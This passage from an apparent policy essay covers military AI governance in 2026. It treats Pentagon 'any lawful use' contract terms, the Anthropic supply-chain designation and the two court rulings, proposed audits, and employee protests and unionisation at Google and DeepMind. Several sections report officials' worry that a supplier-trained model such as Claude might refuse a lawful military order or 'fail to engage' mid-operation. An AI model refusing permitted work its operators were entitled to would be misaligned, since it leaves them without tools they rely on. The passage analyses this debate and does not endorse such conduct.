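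Schölkopf has gone a little further than most. He signed the letter in November and by December was on the committee advising the new laboratory. His role is still only part-time and advisory, much like that of the officers of Detachment 201, though it is for a civilian project and involves no military oath.

Eight companies made a more definite promise at the same summit in Paris. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens pledged to work together on AI projects such as computing centres, chip design and software for testing vehicles (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The companies made this promise, not the individual engineers who will do the work.

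### Independence and military power

European leaders often talk about AI as a race. President Macron said in Paris that "we can win this race", and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, pointed out that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. With its own AI, Europe could keep its hospitals, factories and public services running if a foreign supplier cut it off. This independence matters in international politics, but it is different from the ability to fight a war or spy on other states.

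The new laboratory's aims are scientific and economic. They are strategic only in the broad sense that they could strengthen Europe against other powers, so it would be misleading to say that researchers who join have agreed to military work. Some of the results may still have military uses, especially as the founders want the laboratory to practise open science. They have not settled which licences will apply to its models.

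A separate proposal from the same summit is more directly linked to defence. TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* describes a plan for a privately funded chip design centre that would serve defence, robotics, aerospace and car companies, with the first designs due by 2028. An engineer there could design one chip that ends up in both a car and a missile. Anyone who wants to avoid military work would need to ask about customers before taking the job, because the design might look the same for civilian and military uses.

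### Five questions for three cases

The table puts the five questions from the first section to one case from each region.

| Question | United States: Detachment 201 | China: Zhu's 2023 proposal | Europe: European Future AI Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | Seven executives, each for themselves | Nobody; Zhu makes a request | Seven governments and private partners; scientists advise in a personal capacity |
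| To whom? | The US Army, with an oath to the Constitution | No one; he addresses a national advisory body | One another and the planned laboratory |
| What exactly? | Advice to Army leaders, at least 112 hours a year | He asks the state to give AGI top national priority | Resources worth over €1 billion; governments are still considering the computing hours |
| Under which conditions? | Legal review, ethics training, financial disclosure and military training | None | Each country must complete its own procedures for joining the consortium |
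| With what way out? | An eight-year contract; the Army must accept an early resignation | None needed, since he promises nothing | Unclear while governments are still setting up the consortium |

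## Who sets the terms of military AI work, and who checks them?

War Force recruits know who their customer is. Many more researchers work for companies that sell general-purpose models, and the document that matters most for them is a contract they will probably never read. The US government now dictates the most important term in these contracts.

### Any lawful use

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. AI companies normally sell their models with a usage policy that forbids some legal activities, and a customer who violates the policy breaks the contract. The provision lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's policy.

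Most of the industry accepted the any-lawful-use standard. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to run their AI on its classified networks, and added an eighth within hours. The eight are SpaceX (which owns the AI company xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". A New York Times report in the Miami Herald adds that Anthropic, which had resisted the standard, originally supplied the only AI model on those networks.

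The provision probably matters less to some of the eight than to others. Amazon and Oracle mainly rent out computing power, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Suppliers like these usually let customers decide what to run.

An any-lawful-use term allows whatever the law does not forbid, and the law often forbids little when it comes to AI. No American statute bans weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is the department's own policy, which it can rewrite. American agencies can also buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and an AI system could combine these records into files on millions of people.

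The government's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, sometimes in secret. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard prisoners. The department later withdrew the advice.

### What Google and OpenAI agreed to

Google's contract is not public. Outsiders know about its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and about Google's lack of a veto, only from a report in The Information, a technology news site. According to Engadget, the other companies have no veto either.

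A limit has some value even without a veto. If officials ignored it, Google could complain, decline to renew the contract or perhaps sue, but only if it found out. The contract's phrase about "appropriate" human oversight of weapons is close to the wording of the Pentagon's directive, so Google may have obtained little that the department did not already require of itself.

OpenAI describes firmer limits. In a statement of 8 July, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits are very similar to those over which the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and they seem hard to reconcile with an any-lawful-use term.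 The contracts may define the excluded uses by reference to existing law, and so exclude only what is already illegal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He runs a competitor, and outsiders would need the full contracts to judge whether he was right.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal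 autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. From December he and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

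On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and said the company's concerns were understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to either apply the supply-chain label or compel the company under the Defense Production Act if it refused. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Anthropic is both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without.

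Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and concerned Anthropic's products in military systems. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

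### Two laws and two rulings

Governments use supply-chain designations to keep compromised equipment out of sensitive systems. Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results, which the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) attributes largely to a few words of difference between the laws.

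| | Federal trial court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
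| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, and had acted without giving it the hearing it was due. She also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. A four-page memo by Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company had shown, without contradiction, that it cannot see into, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. That left the government's claim that officials could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin noted that other parts of the government were meanwhile working with the company on its newer model, Mythos.

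Judge Gregory Katsas of the DC Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, whatever its motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas accepting that the company acts with "noble intentions". The majority also thought that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over a contract term, not over its public statements. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas found it reasonable to worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

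Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a security threat. The National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay. This objection is serious because many ordinary suppliers can do the same.

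The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin treated the military usage policy as a written promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas thought the company could enforce it through training. Both descriptions are partly right, since a developer that has no access to a model after delivery can still train it beforehand to refuse some requests. However, the refusals that the government cited in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The Pentagon also tests each new model before approving it, which should reveal most unwanted refusals, though perhaps not a rare one in an unusual emergency.

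On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company complained that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

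### The developer's case and the military's case

Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. The people who train and test a model know a lot about how it fails. If they expect it to kill the wrong people, they have a duty to say so and a good reason not to sell it for that purpose. A crane manufacturer likewise sets a load limit without trying to take over the building site. The argument is weaker for surveillance, because Claude might be very good at it. Anthropic did warn that Claude could collect more about Americans than its users intended, but much of its objection was to the surveillance itself, and there it was claiming any seller's freedom to stay out of something it considers wrong.

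The military needs tools that work when it gives a lawful order. If software refuses an order during an attack, the officer has no time to negotiate with the supplier. Michael told the California court that Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That procedure would work poorly during a missile attack. The government also feared that Anthropic would add more limits later, and its lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

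The military's side also has a democratic argument, since Americans can vote out a president but not Anthropic's board. The America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It considers a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology a risk, even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything.

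These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that it may. They are much weaker reasons for Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military, because he could have had dependable tools just by ending the contract.

The democratic argument also assumes that somebody outside the Pentagon knows how it uses AI. Voters cannot hold officials to account for uses they never hear about, so oversight depends largely on who else can examine those uses.

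### Company principles and review boards

A company has the most influence before it signs a contract. Its staff know how the model behaves, its executives have read the draft, and it can still refuse. Once the model is running on a classified network, the company may be unable to see how it is used.

Company principles last only as long as management supports them. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons without needing any outside body's approval. OpenAI could revise its July statement just as easily, but it would need the Pentagon's agreement to change its signed contracts.

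Most review boards can only advise. In 2022, the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon soon announced a more ambitious plan for such drones anyway, but paused it within days as nine of the board's twelve members resigned. Publicity and the threat of resignation seem to have achieved more than the vote. DeepMind staff have asked Google for an independent ethics body. To be more effective than Axon's board, that body would need to see contracts before anyone signed them and have the power to delay them.

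### Conflicts of interest in Detachment 201

The executives in Detachment 201 advise the Army while working in an industry that sells to it. Three days after the first four took their oath in June 2025, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, which then employed Kevin Weil, one of the four. That summer the Army also reached an agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years with Palantir, the employer of Shyam Sankar, another of the four. Nothing public suggests that either man had a part in these awards. Critics still objected to the arrangement. An officer who hears what the Army wants to buy next has information useful to a seller, and the first four were not going to recuse themselves.

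Ethics officials can see the officers' financial disclosures, but outsiders see much less because officers below the rank of general normally file them confidentially.

The main legal restraint is a criminal statute that bars officials, including reservists on duty, from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their own finances or their employer's. It would stop an officer from helping score their own company's bid. It does not clearly cover the broad advice that Detachment 201 is meant to provide, such as telling generals that the Army should buy more commercial software. Yet an executive's company might gain more from that advice than from any single contract.

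### Congress and the defence bill

Congress is the most powerful outside check on military AI because it can forbid a use, refuse to fund it and demand classified briefings about it. Contracts that allow any lawful use of a model increase Congress's responsibility, because when the law is the only limit, Congress is in effect writing the usage policy.

Congress usually acts through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but this requirement does not prohibit any of them. The act also makes it American policy that AI should not undermine human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

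The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, and lawmakers could add a similar measure to the annual bill. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. A short clause requiring a person to approve every lethal attack would do more than Anthropic's policy could, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. It would also answer the objection that unelected executives are making the rules.

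Congress does not always know enough to write such rules. Secret details go mainly to the armed services and intelligence committees, whose members cannot freely repeat what they hear. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* reports that an executive order now requires contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress. A company hoping for another contract might answer a committee less candidly if it knows that the White House will be told about the request.

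### Courts

Judges can examine evidence the public cannot, including classified files, and they can cancel a government decision. But somebody has to sue and show that the decision harmed them. Anthropic could do that easily because it had lost contracts, but people who suspect secret surveillance generally cannot. In 2013 lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not show that the government was going to intercept their communications. A Google engineer who objects to the Pentagon deal would have just as much trouble getting a court to hear the case.

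Judges are also reluctant to interfere in military decisions during a war. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict (MeriTalk, *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). The two courts had to decide only how the Pentagon may treat a company that refuses to help, not whether it may use AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

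### The press and professional bodies

Reporters have uncovered much of what the public knows, including Google's terms. Claude's use had become a source of friction over a sensitive operation. Anthropic gave the appeals court press reports identifying that operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Journalists can inform people who might stop a contract, but cannot stop one themselves. They depend on insiders who risk their jobs, and possibly prosecution, by talking. In October 2025 most major news organisations handed back their Pentagon passes rather than accept new rules on seeking unauthorised information.

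Professional bodies see no classified work and have little power over programmers. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, tells members in its code of ethics to avoid harm. It can expel members who break the code, but nobody needs its permission to write software.

Psychologists need a state licence to practise, so those who ignore their profession's rules could put their livelihoods at risk. In 2015 the American Psychological Association banned its members from taking part in national security interrogations, after an inquiry found that its officials had colluded with the Pentagon over earlier rules. The military soon cut back its use of psychologists with detainees at Guantánamo Bay. AI researchers need no licence, and university rules, including Germany's civil clauses, don't apply to those who work in companies.

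### What the model's own builders can see

Secrecy weakens nearly all of these checks and keeps developers from learning how the military uses their models. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after eighteen months of vetting. The company still cannot read the military's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The version of Claude for national security customers records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

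The people who trained the model are among those most likely to recognise a strange answer as a malfunction, but they cannot look for one. Most have no security clearance, and even with one they would not get access without a need to know. A cleared engineer who saw something worrying could not tell the rest of the team.

Asking how the military uses a model can also be risky for its supplier. An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael's memo listed the question among the signs that Anthropic had become a danger, even though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Other suppliers have probably concluded that it is safer not to ask.

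### The White House accord

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Amodei signed an agreement with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI also signed. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection for the most capable models. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

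Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It has no legal force, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Still, it was a change for an administration that had distrusted outside evaluators. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed their work as "pseudoscience" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

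Four of the six companies, counting xAI as part of SpaceX, also signed the Pentagon agreements in May. The accord covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that break into other systems. None of its four steps would reveal whether a military customer is keeping to the limits in its contract.

### What an audit of military commitments would need

An auditor of those limits would need a standard clear enough to apply. Two honest people could disagree about whether a targeting system's human oversight was "appropriate", but they would agree much more easily on whether a named officer had approved each target before the attack, provided the system kept a log. The standard should also be public, even if the findings are not. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House was keeping its framework for evaluating AI models private, a decision that Chris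 McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling".

The auditor would need a security clearance, an official need to know, and access to the full contracts and the records of use. Some of those records already exist, and the auditor could sensibly start with the risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. However, a prompt about bombing will look risky whether or not it breaks the contract.

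Neither the Pentagon nor the supplier should be able to choose the auditor or dismiss one who finds a problem. Independent scrutiny of classified work is possible. In Britain, a senior judge serving as Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects secret surveillance and publishes a yearly report. The United States has a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board for counter-terrorism programmes, but in January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving too few to start new investigations.

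The findings would have to go to somebody with the power to act. The congressional committees could see a full report, while the public and the companies' researchers could see a summary of whether the military had kept to each limit. A company that reported a breach would also need protection from retaliation. After the September ruling, a supplier could reasonably fear being given the same label as Anthropic if it insisted on its contract.

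The Pentagon would probably object that an auditor is one more outsider with a veto. One answer is to let the auditor examine records only after an operation, with no power to interrupt it. This review would come too late for anyone harmed by the first misuse, but it could stop the misuse from becoming routine.

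## What has refusal by AI researchers changed?

AI researchers who object to military work have no independent auditor to rely on, so they have protested, boycotted institutions and resigned. Their clearest successes came in 2018, when staff protests led Google to give up a Pentagon contract, and a South Korean university gave foreign academics the assurance they wanted. Google's staff protested again in 2026, but the company signed a broader contract.

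### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out vehicles, people and buildings. Google agreed that September to supply AI tools for the project. According to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to sell to the government. Most of Google's staff learned of the contract only in early 2018, from colleagues and then from the press.

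Google said the software flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses. Many employees were not reassured, because the same analysis could help the military choose targets. In an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, they wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. In early June, Android Authority (2018) counted more than 3,000 signatures and around 12 resignations. A few days later, Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reported more than 4,000 signatures.

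That June, Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers had also refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to win sensitive government contracts, and managers postponed it.

On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. She said the company would not choose the project today because the backlash had been terrible for it, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She added that Google had decided to take it on when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Her reason was damage to the business, so the staff may have won without changing her mind about the ethics.

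A week later Pichai published Google's *AI Principles*, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. This was less than the signers had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as search and rescue, and CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that he did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles. In October Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

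The protest ended Google's part in Maven and produced a company rule against weapons work, but it did not deprive the Pentagon of the technology. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and Palantir eventually became the main one. Computer Weekly notes that Maven has reportedly helped with targeting in the 2026 war on Iran.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's leading science universities, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, a defence company whose parent group had made cluster munitions. The centre planned to work on command systems, object tracking, aircraft training and navigation for large unmanned submarines. Korean press reports also mentioned autonomous weapons.

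Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST for an explanation and received no answer. On 4 April he and more than fifty colleagues from about thirty countries announced a boycott. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI.

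KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, answered almost at once that the university did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons. He promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh and the other signers called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

The boycott worked quickly because the signers threatened to withhold the foreign visits and joint projects that a research university depends on, and asked for an assurance that KAIST's president could easily give in a letter. They also said what would end the boycott, which many protests do not do. But KAIST kept the centre and its partnership with Hanwha, and Shin maintained that it had never planned to build such weapons. If he was right, the boycott produced a public commitment without stopping any research. Outsiders had no way to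 inspect the centre afterwards.

### The pledge against autonomous weapons

That July the Future of Life Institute announced its pledge against lethal autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Stockholm. The signers included Elon Musk and, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research.

It is hard to find a weapon that the pledge prevented. Governments have not agreed on the binding international ban that the signers called for, and no prominent signer is known to have left a job over the pledge in the following years. Musk's company xAI later entered a Pentagon contest to develop software that controls swarms of drones by voice. 김 writes in *구글, 미 국방부 드론 기술 개발 경쟁 프로그램서 자진 철회*, a Korean account of Bloomberg's reporting, that the contest's later stages cover sharing information about targets and running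 missions "from launch to termination". This is close to what the pledge was supposed to rule out, although a signer could argue that a person still commands the swarm.

The pledge did give critics a commitment they could hold powerful signatories to. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who resigned in June 2026, based much of his campaign against the Pentagon contract on Dean's signature.

### Google drops its promise

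On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) quotes the announcement's reason for the change, "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", and reports that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned it.

Since 2018 Google had weighed benefits against risks for potentially harmful uses, but had excluded weapons outright. It then deleted that exclusion and weighed weapons the same way. Turner objects that it is impossible to break a promise to decide each case on its merits. He adds that Hassabis told staff the principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with the deletion.

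The promise that the 2018 protesters won from Google lasted about six years and eight months. Google had become less tolerant of protest before the promise ended. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports that in 2024 the company fired 28 employees who took part in protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military.

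### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The next large protest was over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. In late February 2026, as Anthropic faced a deadline to accept any lawful use of its models, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted their own leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. They thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against one another, and that this would work only while employees did not know their counterparts' positions.

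On 27 February, the press reported more than 300 signatures from Google and over 60 from OpenAI. By 2 March the total was nearly 900, including about 100 from OpenAI. Most people therefore signed after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the evening of the 27th.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. Staff protested, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told her that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of mass surveillance. He cautioned that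 OpenAI had published only a small part of the text and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

The renegotiation is probably the best evidence that protest changed a military AI contract in 2026. But customers and the press were also criticizing OpenAI, so the change can't be attributed to its staff alone.

### The court brief and the search for one powerful ally

In March, eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed the employees' court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited eight of them. He also approached Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who signed.

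The brief had an effect outside the courtroom. Turner quotes a New York Times report of 18 March in which people familiar with the negotiations said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. A former official said the brief had added to their concern that Google might back out again. The 2018 protest was still making some Pentagon officials cautious eight years later. This caution may have delayed a deal, as Turner believes, but it did not get employees better terms.

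Turner had decided in January that Google was prepared for petitions, sit-ins and even a mass resignation of ordinary engineers. He reasoned that a few hard-to-replace people would matter more to Pichai than a hundred others. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to use his influence against an unrestricted deal. Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for.

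He proposed contract language that would rule out untargeted profiling of people and targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body, with two seats for the cloud business, would review contracts and could delay one by up to ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but the company would have to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI staff. Turner says specialists in military and surveillance law thought well of the plan.

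Dean had lunch with Turner on 17 March but did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They never gave Turner an assessment. Dean left Google in the summer. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon.

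### The April letter and the deal

On 27 April Google employees sent Pichai another letter. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) quotes their request that he "refuse classified workloads" altogether. They argued this was the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, because such uses could occur on a secret network without Google's knowledge. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit to set.

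NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* reported an early count of more than 560 signatures, with roughly two-fifths from the AI division and a similar share from the cloud business. Financial Express soon reported over 600, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that there were around a thousand by 4 May.

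News that Google had signed the deal came out within about a day of the letter, so the company must have nearly finished negotiating, or already signed, when Pichai received the letter. According to Bullock, the contract obliges Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful, which the published parts of OpenAI's contract did not seem to require.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and intends to continue. A spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said Google was part of "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. She added that it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

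### Resignations

Few people resigned at first. In June René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, announced that he was leaving and said management had lost its moral compass. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reports that he had come to see the decision as "unavoidable". When Turner published his account in July, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

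More resignations followed in October. Financial Express, citing the BBC, reports that several DeepMind employees resigned within a few weeks. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, said that Google's governance and oversight were not good enough for military and classified use, and that current models were "not robust enough" for it. Sofia Liguori, who had worked on electrical grids, objected to Google's business with the Israeli military as well as the American contract. According to Biddle, she told colleagues in her resignation letter that she no longer thought the technology would do more good than harm.

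Liguori spent a year organising inside the company before she left. In February she helped arrange a demonstration outside the London office, with banners such as "No AI in the kill chain". She now thinks petitions were not enough and that staff "should have gone on strike this year", according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

None of these resignations is known to have changed the Pentagon contract. Liguori's may have made it easier for others to speak. She published her employment contract, which barred researchers for life from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company is considering changing that clause for existing employees because of Liguori's campaign. If it does, researchers who leave will be able to explain why, which Rotblat could not do when he left Los Alamos.

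### The DeepMind union

DeepMind's London staff have tried to make refusal less dependent on individuals. Their union campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its commitment not to develop AI for weapons. In early May 2026, 98 per cent of voting Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition. They and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise both unions as representatives of at least 1,000 people.

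The employees wanted Google to restore its old promise, stop the Israeli and American armed forces using its AI, create an independent ethics body, and give staff the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. One employee told The National that management had ignored petitions with hundreds of signatures and given "non-answers" at staff meetings.

A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" and that the company had always valued constructive dialogue. The claim about the vote was accurate in the sense that only union members had voted, and they may have been a small minority of the staff. On 20 May the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining "on pay, hours and holiday", but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026).

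The talks went badly. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), summarising an article in WIRED, quotes a union official's complaint that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British public body that rules on such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. DeepMind replied that it respected employees' right to decide, had listened to supporters and opponents of the union, and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

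Ten days earlier, Google had opened its British offices to recruiters from a different union, Prospect. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did so after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. The move was therefore not a concession to the military protest.

The organisers hope that more than half of the London staff will vote. Even if they win, they may not get the right to refuse projects. DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts and technologies employees work on. The law largely supports DeepMind's position. When the committee orders a British employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

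A recognised union could still press for more and ballot its members on a strike. British law protects strikes only if they are mainly about matters such as the workers' own terms and duties. A dispute over whether an engineer must accept a military assignment might qualify, but one over whom Google sells Gemini to probably would not.

### Why did protest end a contract in 2018 but not in 2026?

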